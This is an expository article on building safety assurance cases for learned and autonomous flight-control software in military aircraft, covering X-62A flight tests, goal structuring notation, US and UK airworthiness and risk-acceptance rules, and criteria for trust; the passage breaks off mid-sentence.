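# Safety assurance cases for autonomous functions in flight-critical military systems

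## Flight-critical autonomy and the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce such arguments, and military engineers now write them for aircraft in which software makes decisions that pilots used to make. The hardest cases concern software whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. Before such an aircraft flies, a person in authority has to sign an approval, and the assurance case sets out the grounds for it.

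The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, uses to test new flight control schemes. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some of those agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a dogfighting programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so even a human pilot only requests a movement, and a flight control computer works out how to produce it. The neural network sent the same kind of request in the pilot's place. The work has since moved on to live sensors. In eight flights that ended in April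 2026, agents used the jet's own infrared data to steer 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

Such agents sometimes surprise the people on board. In autumn 2025 the school flew Have Remy, a project on dodging simulated missiles. Flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Approval for that flight could not depend on predicting the network's manoeuvres.

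### Flight-critical, safety-critical, mission-critical

A flight-critical function is one whose failure or wrong behaviour can directly cause loss of control, loss of the aircraft or death. Safety-critical is a broader term for any function whose failure can injure people or do serious damage, even if the equipment is not on the aircraft, so a ground radar that keeps other traffic clear of a drone may also be safety-critical. A mission-critical function is one whose failure defeats the purpose of the flight. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), gives the example of a reconnaissance drone whose operators care more about getting its pictures back than about recovering the drone.

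Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, listed six hazards for a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation beside a crewed lead aircraft. Four can lead to death, damage on the ground or a damaged aircraft: coming too close to another aircraft or to terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring hard enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. The other two, losing the recorded data and failing to carry out the planned operations, lead only to a failed mission. They add that a failed mission also carries a safety risk, because a crew then has to fly the test again.

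How critical a function is depends on the aircraft around it as well as on the software. For example, an agent might choose a steep dive to escape a missile. On the X-62A, a protection system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet nears one of them the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. A badly judged dive therefore only spoils a test point. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that the school was handing the jet to "completely unproven robots" and still rated every such flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. If the same network flew an uncrewed jet and its commands went to the flight controls without an independent check, the same dive, started too low, would destroy the aircraft. The decision to dive would then be flight-critical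 instead of mission-critical, even though the network had not changed. This matters for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, because they have no safety pilot on board to take over.

Relying on a protective layer makes that layer flight-critical, so someone has to show that it works. On the X-62A, this applies to the limits and the safety pilot. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that places a verified filter between a neural network and the aircraft. This is an instance of run-time assurance, in which a simpler part corrects a less trusted controller. Even with this filter, the paper classes every function in the design as safety-critical except the monitoring done by the data recorder.

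### Automatic, autonomous and learned

People often use these words as steps on one ladder, which causes confusion, because they answer different questions.

An automatic function follows a fixed rule to reach a target that someone else has set. The first aircraft autopilot, built by the Sperry Corporation in 1912, used measurements of heading and attitude to move the elevator and rudder. A common modern form, the PID controller, compares the desired state with the actual one and adds corrections proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. The rule is short enough for an engineer to write out in full and analyse. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), reports that a single control law that adapted itself could cover everything from take-off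 to high-speed cruise, but that regulators consider such laws too unpredictable. It adds that manufacturers therefore use as many as 30 separate laws, each with its own certification, and complex rules for the transitions between them.

Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions, and the AIAA defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals within delegated, bounded authority, with little or no outside control. The white paper compares the layers of autonomy to ranks in an army. A general selects objectives, a lieutenant turns them into paths, and a private carries out the movement. Most engineers would call the private's layer automated rather than autonomous. Mission autonomy, the software that decides where an aircraft should fly or how it should manoeuvre and then sends commands to the flight control system, belongs to the upper layers. The ACE agents did not fit neatly into one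 layer because they both chose the tactics and moved the stick.

A learned component is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most air-combat agents, the network receives the state of a simulated aircraft, issues a command, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make commands that earn more reward more likely. After thousands to millions of these exchanges, the result is a policy, a mapping from what the aircraft senses to what it does.

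Autonomy does not require learning. In 2015 the Test Pilot School's Have Raider project tested an autonomous wingman that used traditional control theory to rejoin its leader, and Hobbs and colleagues planned to have a neural network do almost the same task. A learned component also doesn't have to be autonomous, since a network may only recommend a course and leave the decision to the pilot.

Learning changes what an engineer can verify. Once training stops, the network is normally deterministic, so the same input always yields the same command. But a slightly different input may yield a drastically different command, and engineers have no written rule from which to work out where these jumps occur. Exhaustive testing is impractical, as Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for a complex autonomous controller. If neither inspection nor testing is sufficient,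 the remaining option is to combine several kinds of partial evidence and explain why the combination is enough.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case provides that explanation in writing. DO-178C, civil aviation's software guideline, lists the activities a developer must carry out and the records that must prove they were done. Alves and colleagues point out that the guideline leaves implicit why those activities should make an aircraft safe. The committee behind it presumably argued that question at length.

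An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the aircraft will stay inside the test range". Evidence, such as test results, a mathematical proof or an inspection record, supports a claim directly. The argument explains why the evidence is enough. If it can't connect the evidence to the claim in one step, the author divides the claim into sub-claims and supports each of them. Context specifies what the words refer to, including the version of the aircraft and the operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which the author makes the claim. An assumption is something the author takes as true without support.

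A small software example from Alves and colleagues shows why an assurance case should set out its argument separately from its evidence. The claim is that a program is correct, and the evidence is a set of test results with a description of how thoroughly the tests cover the program. This evidence applies to the aircraft only if the program on board is the one the engineers tested. Test reports alone, however good, would not reveal that the case also needs version records and a sentence explaining what they are for.

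Safety cases developed in Britain's high-hazard industries. Nuclear operators wrote them early on, and after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led the government to require one for every offshore installation. They were almost entirely narrative text, which was often unclear and hard to follow, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. Researchers at York had begun to draw the arguments as diagrams, and Tim Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, gave the notation a systematic method and a set of reusable argument patterns. A user community published a standard for the notation in 2011, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published the third version, *GSN Community Standard*, in 2021.

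In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how the author breaks a goal into smaller goals. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear at the side. Filled arrowheads mean "is supported by", hollow ones mean "in context of", and a separate mark shows that a branch is unfinished. Denney and Pai's *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* applies GSN to an unmanned helicopter of up to 1,000 pounds. The top goal is that its operations are safe. One strategy divides the argument by phase of flight, and another takes each hazard in turn. An assumption at the side states that the list of hazards is complete and correct, and the whole argument below it depends on that assumption.

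The main alternative to GSN, claims-argument-evidence (CAE), uses only the three kinds of node in its name. The argument node serves the same purpose as a GSN strategy and also records why the support is sufficient. Context and assumptions go into the claims or into that reasoning. The choice between the notations is largely a matter of taste. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also offers a simplified version of GSN. The international standard described in iTeh's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines a common vocabulary but does not prescribe any diagram. It also sets no requirements for the quality of the content, so a case that fully conforms to it can still be wrong.

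### A worked example: the altitude floor

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports tests on the X-62A of software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a safe backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In one test, in September 2024, the altitude floor was 18,700 feet. The pilot began just under 21,000 feet, pushed against a ceiling, and then tried to fly down through the floor, but the aircraft stayed above it.

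As mathematics the requirement takes one line:

$$h = H - 18{,}700 \ge 0$$

where H is the altitude in feet. Meeting it takes more than watching the altimeter. In the model that the team used, a jet with its wings level changes altitude at the rate V sin θ, where V is its airspeed and θ its pitch angle. At 600 feet per second and 30 degrees nose-down it loses 300 feet every second. At 19,000 feet such a jet still satisfies the inequality and has one second left. The software therefore has to calculate whether the backup manoeuvre, a level turn, would keep the aircraft above the floor if it began now. Call a state recoverable if the answer is yes.

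The team published a proof and flight records, not a safety case, but their material is enough to fill a small GSN tree:

- Goal 1: While the software is engaged, the aircraft will not descend below 18,700 feet.
  - Context: the X-62A over the Edwards range, banked less than 90 degrees.
  - Assumption: the mathematical model matches the real jet closely enough for the proof to carry over.
  - Strategy: show that the rule for limiting commands is sound, then that the real aircraft carries it out.
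    - Goal 2: In the model, an aircraft that starts in a recoverable state stays above the floor.
      - Solution: the mathematical proof.
    - Goal 3: The software on the jet applies the rule, and the jet follows the resulting commands.
      - Solution: recordings from flights in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

The weak point is the assumption that the model matches the aircraft closely enough. The model treats the jet as a point mass in still air, with its nose pointing exactly along its path and a simple delay between command and response. In a separate flight test, the software kept the commanded load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity) between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured value overshot those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to actuators that are more complicated than their model, and they cite work on drones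 and legged robots in which proofs about crude models gave practical guarantees for the real machines. That seems a fair defence for an altitude floor thousands of feet above the desert, but the same assumption would need far better support at 200 feet above the ground in a downdraught.

The context line limits the argument as much as the assumption does. The backup turn presumes an upright aircraft, and a human pilot flew all these tests. The missile-dodging agents of Have Remy would routinely roll 180 degrees and pull. That behaviour lies outside the tree's context, so an engineer who wanted to place this floor under one of them could not reuse the tree unchanged. The case would need a different backup manoeuvre and new test flights.

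Goals 2 and 3 also rest on different kinds of reasoning. The proof is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The flight recordings support their goal inductively. The software passed all 14 of its test points in five flights, which makes success on the next flight more likely but does not guarantee it. Most safety cases use both kinds of reasoning, and they seem to need both. A proof concerns a model, and only measurement can connect that model to a particular jet. Some theory is still needed because the measurements cover only a few flights and have to be extended to others.

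Engineers disagree about how much induction to allow in an assurance case. Most accept a step if the support strongly suggests the conclusion, but Alves and colleagues require any step that combines sub-claims into a larger claim to be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the sub-claims has to accept the larger claim. In steps that rest on evidence, the evidence only has to pass a threshold of credibility.

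The altitude tree fails that test. Goal 1 does not follow even if Goals 2 and 3 and the assumption are all true, because nothing in the tree ensures that the aircraft is in a recoverable state when the crew switches the software on. A crew that engaged it at 19,000 feet in a steep dive could still descend through the floor. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. A reader who required only that the sub-claims strongly suggest Goal 1 might well have accepted the tree despite this defeater. Adding a third sub-claim, that the software engages only in a recoverable state, would close the gap, with a test of the engagement check as its evidence.

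The strict rule has a drawback, because an author can make any step deductive by adding the premise that nothing else will go wrong, which no evidence can support. Alves and colleagues acknowledge this problem for systems in unpredictable surroundings. They would allow a catch-all sub-claim for the unknown, openly marked as unsupported, because they consider a visible gap, however ugly, better than a hidden one. They would still prefer that engineers improve the system until it needs no such sub-claim.

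## What the case must prove, and to whom

The amount of argument an assurance case needs depends on who has to accept it, and the American and British military authorities assign that decision to different people. In the United States, a programme mainly shows that its aircraft meets a list of criteria, and acquisition officials accept the remaining risk. In Britain, the programme has to argue that the aircraft is safe in a particular use, and the commander whose people will fly it has to take responsibility for the argument.

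### The American list of criteria

MIL-HDBK-516C, the Pentagon's handbook of airworthiness criteria, dates from December 2014 and covers the whole aircraft, from structures and engines to crew systems and software. Each criterion comes with a standard for meeting it and a method of compliance, such as analysis, inspection or flight test. The programme office buying the aircraft selects the criteria that apply and adapts them where necessary. The resulting list is the certification basis. Specialists at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center review the list and the evidence, and a senior engineering official there, the Technical Airworthiness Authority, signs the approval. If the aircraft fails a criterion, the office can change the design, or assess the risk of flying anyway and ask someone to accept that risk under MIL-STD-882E.

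Learned software typically does not meet all the verification expectations in Section 15 of the handbook, which covers computers and software. According to the USAF airworthiness advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), this is because designers of traditional airborne software define its states, data flow and expected outcomes in advance. The advisory does not forbid learned designs. It tells programme offices that such designs may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and that the offices should consult the centre's specialists early, but it does not specify the architectures or criteria. The programme office therefore has to persuade its reviewers that the substitutes protect people as well as the original criteria would. This requires an argument, even though the American process does not ask for a safety case.

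### The British argument

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, now in its eighth issue, requires an Air System Safety Case for every aircraft on or destined for the UK military register, except the lowest-risk classes of drone. The guidance gives the argument priority over the evidence, however much evidence there is.

The case has one owner at a time. During development, this is the Senior Responsible Owner, who is accountable for the programme. An Operating Duty Holder takes over before the aircraft enters service. Duty holders are commanders, and the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* describes them as legally accountable individuals. Whoever is responsible for the test flying owns a separate case for it.

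The future operator endorses the safety case when the programme applies for outline funding and again for full funding, and the regulator writes a scrutiny statement each time. The regulator reviews the case again before it activates the aircraft's registration. An independent assessor, free of commercial pressure and pressure of rank, must examine the case before the aircraft enters service. The duty holder then signs a Safety Statement, a personal declaration that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and reviews it at least once a year. A risk is ALARP when reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

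In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting, whereas the use of military aircraft varies greatly from one capability to the next. The same reasoning supports a single owner for learned software, because its behaviour can change when conditions do. But a commander who knows the mission may know little about neural networks. RA 1205 partly addresses this problem, since it provides that a group of qualified specialists should help to set the safety requirements if no operator has experience of a new technology. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) plans to review both RA 1205 and the manual in the financial year 2026/27.

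### From a hazard to a level of rigour

MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon published in 2012 and amended in 2023, grades each hazard by the worst harm it could credibly cause and how likely that harm is. Harm is Catastrophic if it includes a death or, in the 2012 text, a loss of $10 million or more. Critical harm includes permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm causes someone to miss at least a day of work, and anything less is Negligible. Likelihood runs from Frequent, meaning the harm is likely to happen often in the life of one item, to Improbable, meaning one can assume it will never happen.

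| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grade determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but only the official who oversees a group of programmes can accept a Serious one, and only the service's top acquisition executive can accept a High one. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also concur. Unlike the British duty holder, who accepts the risk, the American user can only give or withhold agreement.

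This matrix breaks down for software, because nobody can read a failure rate off a program as they can off a batch of pumps. The standard therefore replaces likelihood with a control category, which expresses how much authority the software has:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene.
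3. Redundant fault-tolerant: the software issues a command that something else has to complete, and independent protections cover each hazardous condition.
4. Influential: the software only informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact.

Category and severity together give a criticality index, in which 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
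|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For example, an uncrewed jet might fly 500 feet from a crewed fighter, with software that decides when and in which direction to break away to avoid a collision. The hazard is that the jet turns the wrong way. A collision would probably kill the pilot, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the wrong turn closes the gap at 250 feet per second, the pilot has two seconds. An operator on the ground could not notice the error, decide and send a command in that time, so the function is in category 1, with an index of 1.

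If the designers add an independent monitor that can detect the wrong turn and override it within those two seconds, the function moves to category 2, but its index is still 1. The monitor makes the aircraft safer, yet the standard requires just as much work on the monitored software. For a hazard that can kill, the index falls to 2 only in category 3, where the software no longer completes its own commands.

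At index 1, engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then carry out in-depth safety testing. Analysing a neural network's code doesn't show which way the jet will turn, because the code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and the result depends on the trained weights. If the team leaves a required task incomplete, the standard classifies the software's contribution as a High risk. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. For a neural network, there may be no adequate way to do the missing work, even with funding.

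### How rare a lost aircraft must be

British regulators do set numerical safety targets for hardware. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1230 Issue 6* allowed no more than one aircraft loss from a technical fault per million flying hours, and set the same limit for technical failures that led to a death. The regulator dropped this single target in November 2024. Its *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024) explains that users disagreed about what the number covered, that it did not suit every type of aircraft, and that lifejackets and life rafts could improve the figure for deaths without making the aircraft more airworthy.

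The present rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1230* in its seventh issue, sets a target for each failure condition, meaning each way in which technical failures can endanger the aircraft. The method comes from civil aviation. Accident records suggested that technical causes brought down about one airliner in every 10 million flying hours. Regulators assumed that a large airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and so allowed each of them one occurrence in a billion hours:

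$$100 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-7} \text{ per flying hour}$$

The military benchmarks are looser.

| Aircraft | Limit for one failure condition, per flying hour |
|---|---|
| Combat aircraft of military design | $10^{-8}$ |
| Certified uncrewed aircraft above 5,670 kg | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| Certified uncrewed aircraft up to 5,670 kg | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| Uncrewed aircraft in the less regulated S2 class | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ |

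The looser end of each range for certified uncrewed aircraft assumes no more than 10 catastrophic failure conditions. For a simple light drone, 10 conditions at one in a million per hour add up to one loss in 100,000 hours. A complex light drone with 100 conditions at the stricter limit has the same loss rate. The same arithmetic gives about one loss in a million hours for the heavier drones and the combat aircraft, which matches the old target.

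These limits are stricter than the American grades suggest. A failure condition at $10^{-8}$ per hour has an 8 in 100,000 chance of occurring during an 8,000-hour airframe life. If the example figures in an appendix to MIL-STD-882E are read as lifetime chances, that is Remote, and a Remote catastrophe is a Serious risk. Hardware that meets a British benchmark can therefore still need approval from someone above the programme manager in the United States, unless the American programme has set its own scale, as the standard allows.

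To judge whether a rate per hour is fair to the person exposed, one also has to convert it to a yearly risk. At the old limit of one death in a million hours, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year has a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying from technical failure that year. Risktec, a safety consultancy, puts the highest tolerable yearly risk in hazardous industries at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, though these general industrial figures do not bind any air force.

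None of the targets applies to software. RA 1230 states that software cannot have a predicted failure probability, and calls for good design practice, with more rigour where failure would be worse. So a safety case can't cite RA 1230 as authority for a claim that a neural network will fail less than once in 100 million hours.

### Three aircraft, three top claims

For a crewed fighter, losing the aircraft puts the pilot's life at risk, so the top claim must cover both. It might read, "In the stated role, the risks to the crew, the ground staff and the public are tolerable and ALARP." An ejection seat may reduce deaths, but under RA 1230 designers should assess it separately, so that the seat does not hide a poor airframe.

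Without a pilot on board, the public becomes the main concern. A simple estimate of expected deaths on the ground per flying hour is

$$E = \lambda \rho A$$

where λ is the number of uncontrolled crashes per hour, ρ the number of people per square kilometre and A the area, in square kilometres, in which a crash kills everyone. Take a drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours and has a lethal area of 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres. Over a test range with one person per 100 square kilometres, E is one death in a billion hours. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre it is one in 10,000. The method that drone regulators share internationally, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), aims for no more than one death on the ground in a million hours. The drone meets that target a thousand times over above the range and misses it by a factor of 100 above the town,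 with the same software on board.

Over a test range, the top claim can therefore be much narrower, namely that the aircraft or its wreckage will stay inside the cleared area. The evidence concerns the boundary, the system that ends the flight and the procedure for keeping people out. Nobody has to show that the learned controller flies well. RA 1205 allows this kind of argument for test flying, where the case may rest on the competence of the trials staff and the control of the surroundings. The evidence does not show that the same jet is safe to fly outside the range.

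Some uncrewed aircraft, such as the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet from the American company Kratos, are built to be cheap enough to lose. The top claim for such an aircraft might allow it to crash, but no more often than a stated rate and only where it is unlikely to hit anyone. In the S2 class, the limit on uncontrolled loss is typically $10^{-n}$ per hour, where n is an assurance level that rises with the risk of the operation. Level 2 therefore permits one crash in 100 hours.

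Price affects the American grading too. Losing a $5 million jet without harming anyone is Critical, whereas losing a $25 million jet in the same way is Catastrophic. For the cheaper jet, an independent monitor does reduce the required analysis, because a Critical hazard in category 2 has an index of 2 and the team may omit the analysis of code. If the jet flies beside a crewed fighter, however, a collision can kill the pilot, so the claim about collisions has to be as strong as it would be for an expensive aircraft.

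### Criteria that assume a pilot or a readable control law

Some criteria, such as those for cockpit displays and escape systems, clearly concern pilots, and a programme can strike them out for an uncrewed aircraft. Others depend on a pilot less obviously. Engineers judge flying qualities largely by asking test pilots to rate how hard they had to work to fly a task precisely. A neural network has no workload to rate, and it might acceptably fly an aircraft that would exhaust a human, or fail in one that pilots rate highly. Even the definition of a failure condition that RA 1230 borrows from an industry guide refers to effects on the aircraft "and / or its occupants", but not on people under the flight path. RA 1230's target for deaths covers the crew and those who work with the aircraft, so any protection for the public comes indirectly from the limit on lost aircraft or from a separate method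 such as SORA.

Stability criteria assume that engineers can analyse the control law. Engineers commonly ask for a gain margin of 6 decibels, meaning the response of the control loop could double before the aircraft became unstable, and a phase margin of 45 degrees, which allows for delay. They calculate both from a linear approximation of the control law at each flight condition. They can approximate a neural network in the same way at a single point, but the approximation may not hold a short distance away. Good margins at every tested point are therefore weaker evidence of stability for a neural network than for a conventional controller.

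The criteria for software assume that engineers can break each requirement down into smaller ones and trace them to the code. British regulators identify this assumption as the main difficulty with AI. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) notes that AI differs significantly from traditional software in its low-level requirements and how they are verified, and concedes that it cannot yet prescribe a solution unless the architecture limits what the AI can do. It recommends that developers freeze the network after training, use it only in a defined operating domain and limit its behaviour with conventionally built safety monitors. It also advises them to allow for anomalous behaviour and mitigate it.

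JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, adds duties across defence. It makes five ethical principles binding on AI projects (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability) and requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for them. The Military Aviation Authority considers reliability especially relevant. Developers must define performance targets for the AI component and demonstrate that it meets them, with a confidence that matches the risk. Where AI replaces a pilot or older software, they may be able to argue that it is at least equivalent overall to what it replaces. Such an argument could permit a collision-avoidance network that is worse than a pilot in head-on encounters if it is sufficiently better in others. A duty holder who expects mostly head-on encounters would have good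 reason to reject that argument.

The regulator's next guidance on AI will probably also be advisory, according to its programme of work for 2026/27. European defence bodies have not filled the gap either. The European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria were developed from the American handbook and share many of its assumptions, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI offers common terms and recommendations, but an engineer could not certify an aircraft against it. Civil regulators have made more progress on standards for learned software, and the British notice refers developers to their work.

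### Accepting more risk in war

British rules already let the expected benefit affect the decision. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1210*, duty holders first reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), then weigh what is left against the benefit of the activity. In war the benefit may be much larger, and caution can also cause casualties. Suppose that in every 1,000 sorties missiles bring down 20 jets, and that a learned evasive manoeuvre would halve this figure but fly one jet into the ground. Without the manoeuvre, nine more aircraft would be lost per 1,000 sorties, along with any crews.

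The first objection is that the estimate of one jet may be wrong. If the true figure were 20, the manoeuvre would raise total losses from 20 to 30, and an air force can't easily tell whether the figure is one or 20 before it has flown a great deal. The British notice on AI warns that such risks may be hard to quantify and requires the safety case to include the uncertainty. A hidden defect would also be present in every aircraft with the same network, so the losses could happen together if an enemy found the conditions that trigger it.

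A second objection is that an air force that gets used to accepting risks without scrutiny will lose aircraft and crews it needs for fighting. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2025 to March 2026* calls a strong safety culture fundamental to operational effectiveness and lasting readiness for war. Government policy also limits what military necessity can justify. Where Parliament has exempted a military activity from civil safety law, the Military Aviation Authority must regulate it so that the outcome is, as far as reasonably practicable, at least as safe as the law would require.

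The case for accepting more risk seems strongest where the danger is to an uncrewed aircraft and its mission. It is weakest for the protections that keep the aircraft away from crewed jets and towns, because the people in them gain little from a bolder manoeuvre and have not agreed to the danger. A commander could reasonably accept an agent that often loses its aircraft to the enemy and still insist on full evidence for the collision-avoidance software.

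Named people, not the developers, decide whether to accept the risk. In Britain the duty holder decides within set limits. A risk that might cause wider public concern must be referred at least to the Senior Duty Holder, and under a 2024 consultation draft from the Military Aviation Authority, the Secretary of State should also be told before anyone accepts it. If a design change takes an aircraft below its accepted level of safety, RA 1230 directs the authorities to consider an Operational Emergency Clearance, a formal route for urgent cases. In wartime, American programmes use the same hierarchy of acquisition officials as in peacetime, while commanders decide which missions justify flying. The use of weapons is approved separately under DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023.

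## Trust criteria for the system and for the people who rely on it

Officials who accept the risk of flying an autonomous aircraft often say they trust it, which can mean three different things. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated task. Trust, in the strict sense, is a person's willingness to rely on the system. Permission is an authority's decision to let people use it.

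Suppose a navy has software that lands a helicopter by itself in an unprepared field. The software could be trustworthy, trusted by crews, or cleared by the authority without being either of the other two. It might handle every suitable field safely, while crews keep switching it off and the authority, which has seen too few tests, refuses to clear it. Crews might come to rely on an uncleared prototype after a week of smooth landings, although its sensors can't detect power lines. Or the authority might clear an update based on tests of the previous version, although the update misjudges slopes and crews refuse to use it.

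Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system assured when the authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise a specified use. By that definition, clearing a system on the basis of tests of the wrong version does not make it assured. Tate considers a system trustworthy if, when used correctly, it dependably does its task well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and if its intended users dependably use it correctly. Because of the last condition, trustworthiness depends on people as well as software. Tate cites AI aids for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in ordinary practice without improving detection.

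He concludes that developers cannot build trust into a system, partly because different people need different evidence. A commander needs an assurance case, whereas an operator needs training, familiarity and a suitable interface. The public may respond to things a regulator would ignore. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, for example, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight.

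### Five criteria and the evidence for them

Defence researchers have proposed several lists of what makes a system worth trusting. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, name intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. They used the list to design a decision aid for engaging targets, and experts in a large exercise gave the aid positive feedback. This feedback is weak support for using the list in flight-critical work, because people can approve of an unsafe decision aid. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, draw principles from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, including that operators should see the system's status and be able to switch functions off. Most of these ideas fit under five criteria.

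| Criterion | Meaning for an autonomous aircraft | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It performs the task throughout its operating domain | Scored trials across the domain, including bad weather and degraded sensors |
| Predictability | People who know the situation can foresee roughly what it will do | Crews' forecasts of its next manoeuvre, checked against the flight; repeated runs from almost identical starting points |
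| Integrity | It pursues the goal its operators set, and nobody has tampered with it | Tests in which a wrong action would earn a high score; version records; attempted intrusions by a friendly security team |
| Understandable behaviour | The crew can tell what it is doing and why, early enough to use the information | Crews' decisions with and without the display, including when the software is wrong |
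| Control | An authorised person can redirect or stop it, and the aircraft stays safe afterwards | Stop commands at the worst point of a manoeuvre, and over a delayed or jammed data link |

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable to the people who rely on it. The Have Remy agent was presumably deterministic, yet its left turn surprised the crew. In combat, predictability can also conflict with competence, because an enemy may exploit a manoeuvre he can foresee. A reasonable compromise is to require predictability only where friendly pilots need it, for instance in how close the aircraft will come to them.

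AIAA distinguishes three parts of understandable behaviour: knowing what a system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Tate would count an explanation as useful only if it improves people's reliance on the system or their confidence in a specific claim. A display that pilots like but that doesn't help them catch errors would fail his test. An off switch gives little useful control over a jet a few feet behind a tanker unless something else can then fly the jet safely away.

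### Between an aircraft's clearance and a pilot's qualification

The US Navy approves aircraft and pilots separately, and Costello (2020) argues in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* that an autonomous pilot fits neither process. Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command clear the aircraft after specialists in software, flight controls and other fields review the evidence. The clearance certifies that a qualified pilot can use the aircraft safely for its mission.

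A squadron's commanding officer decides who is a qualified pilot. Candidates must log enough hours and complete a syllabus, but the decision rests on the commander's trust in their judgement when something unexpected happens. Jet pilots usually qualify within two and a half years of joining a fleet squadron. Helicopter pilots must also face a board of squadron leaders, who test their judgement under pressure.

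The engineers' clearance depended mainly on a qualified person to deal with whatever they had not foreseen, and an autonomous system has no pilot in control to do this. The commander can't make up for the missing pilot by judging the software as he would a junior officer, because he has no experience of doing so. Earlier naval automation avoided the problem. For automatic carrier landings, engineers must show with 95% confidence that the average touchdown point of the arresting hook lies within 15 feet of the ideal, and a pilot stays ready to take over. The X-47, an uncrewed jet that landed on a carrier in 2013, followed fixed responses to every emergency its designers had anticipated, and a human could override it.

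Costello, then a serving naval officer, worked with clearance officials on a method with eight steps:

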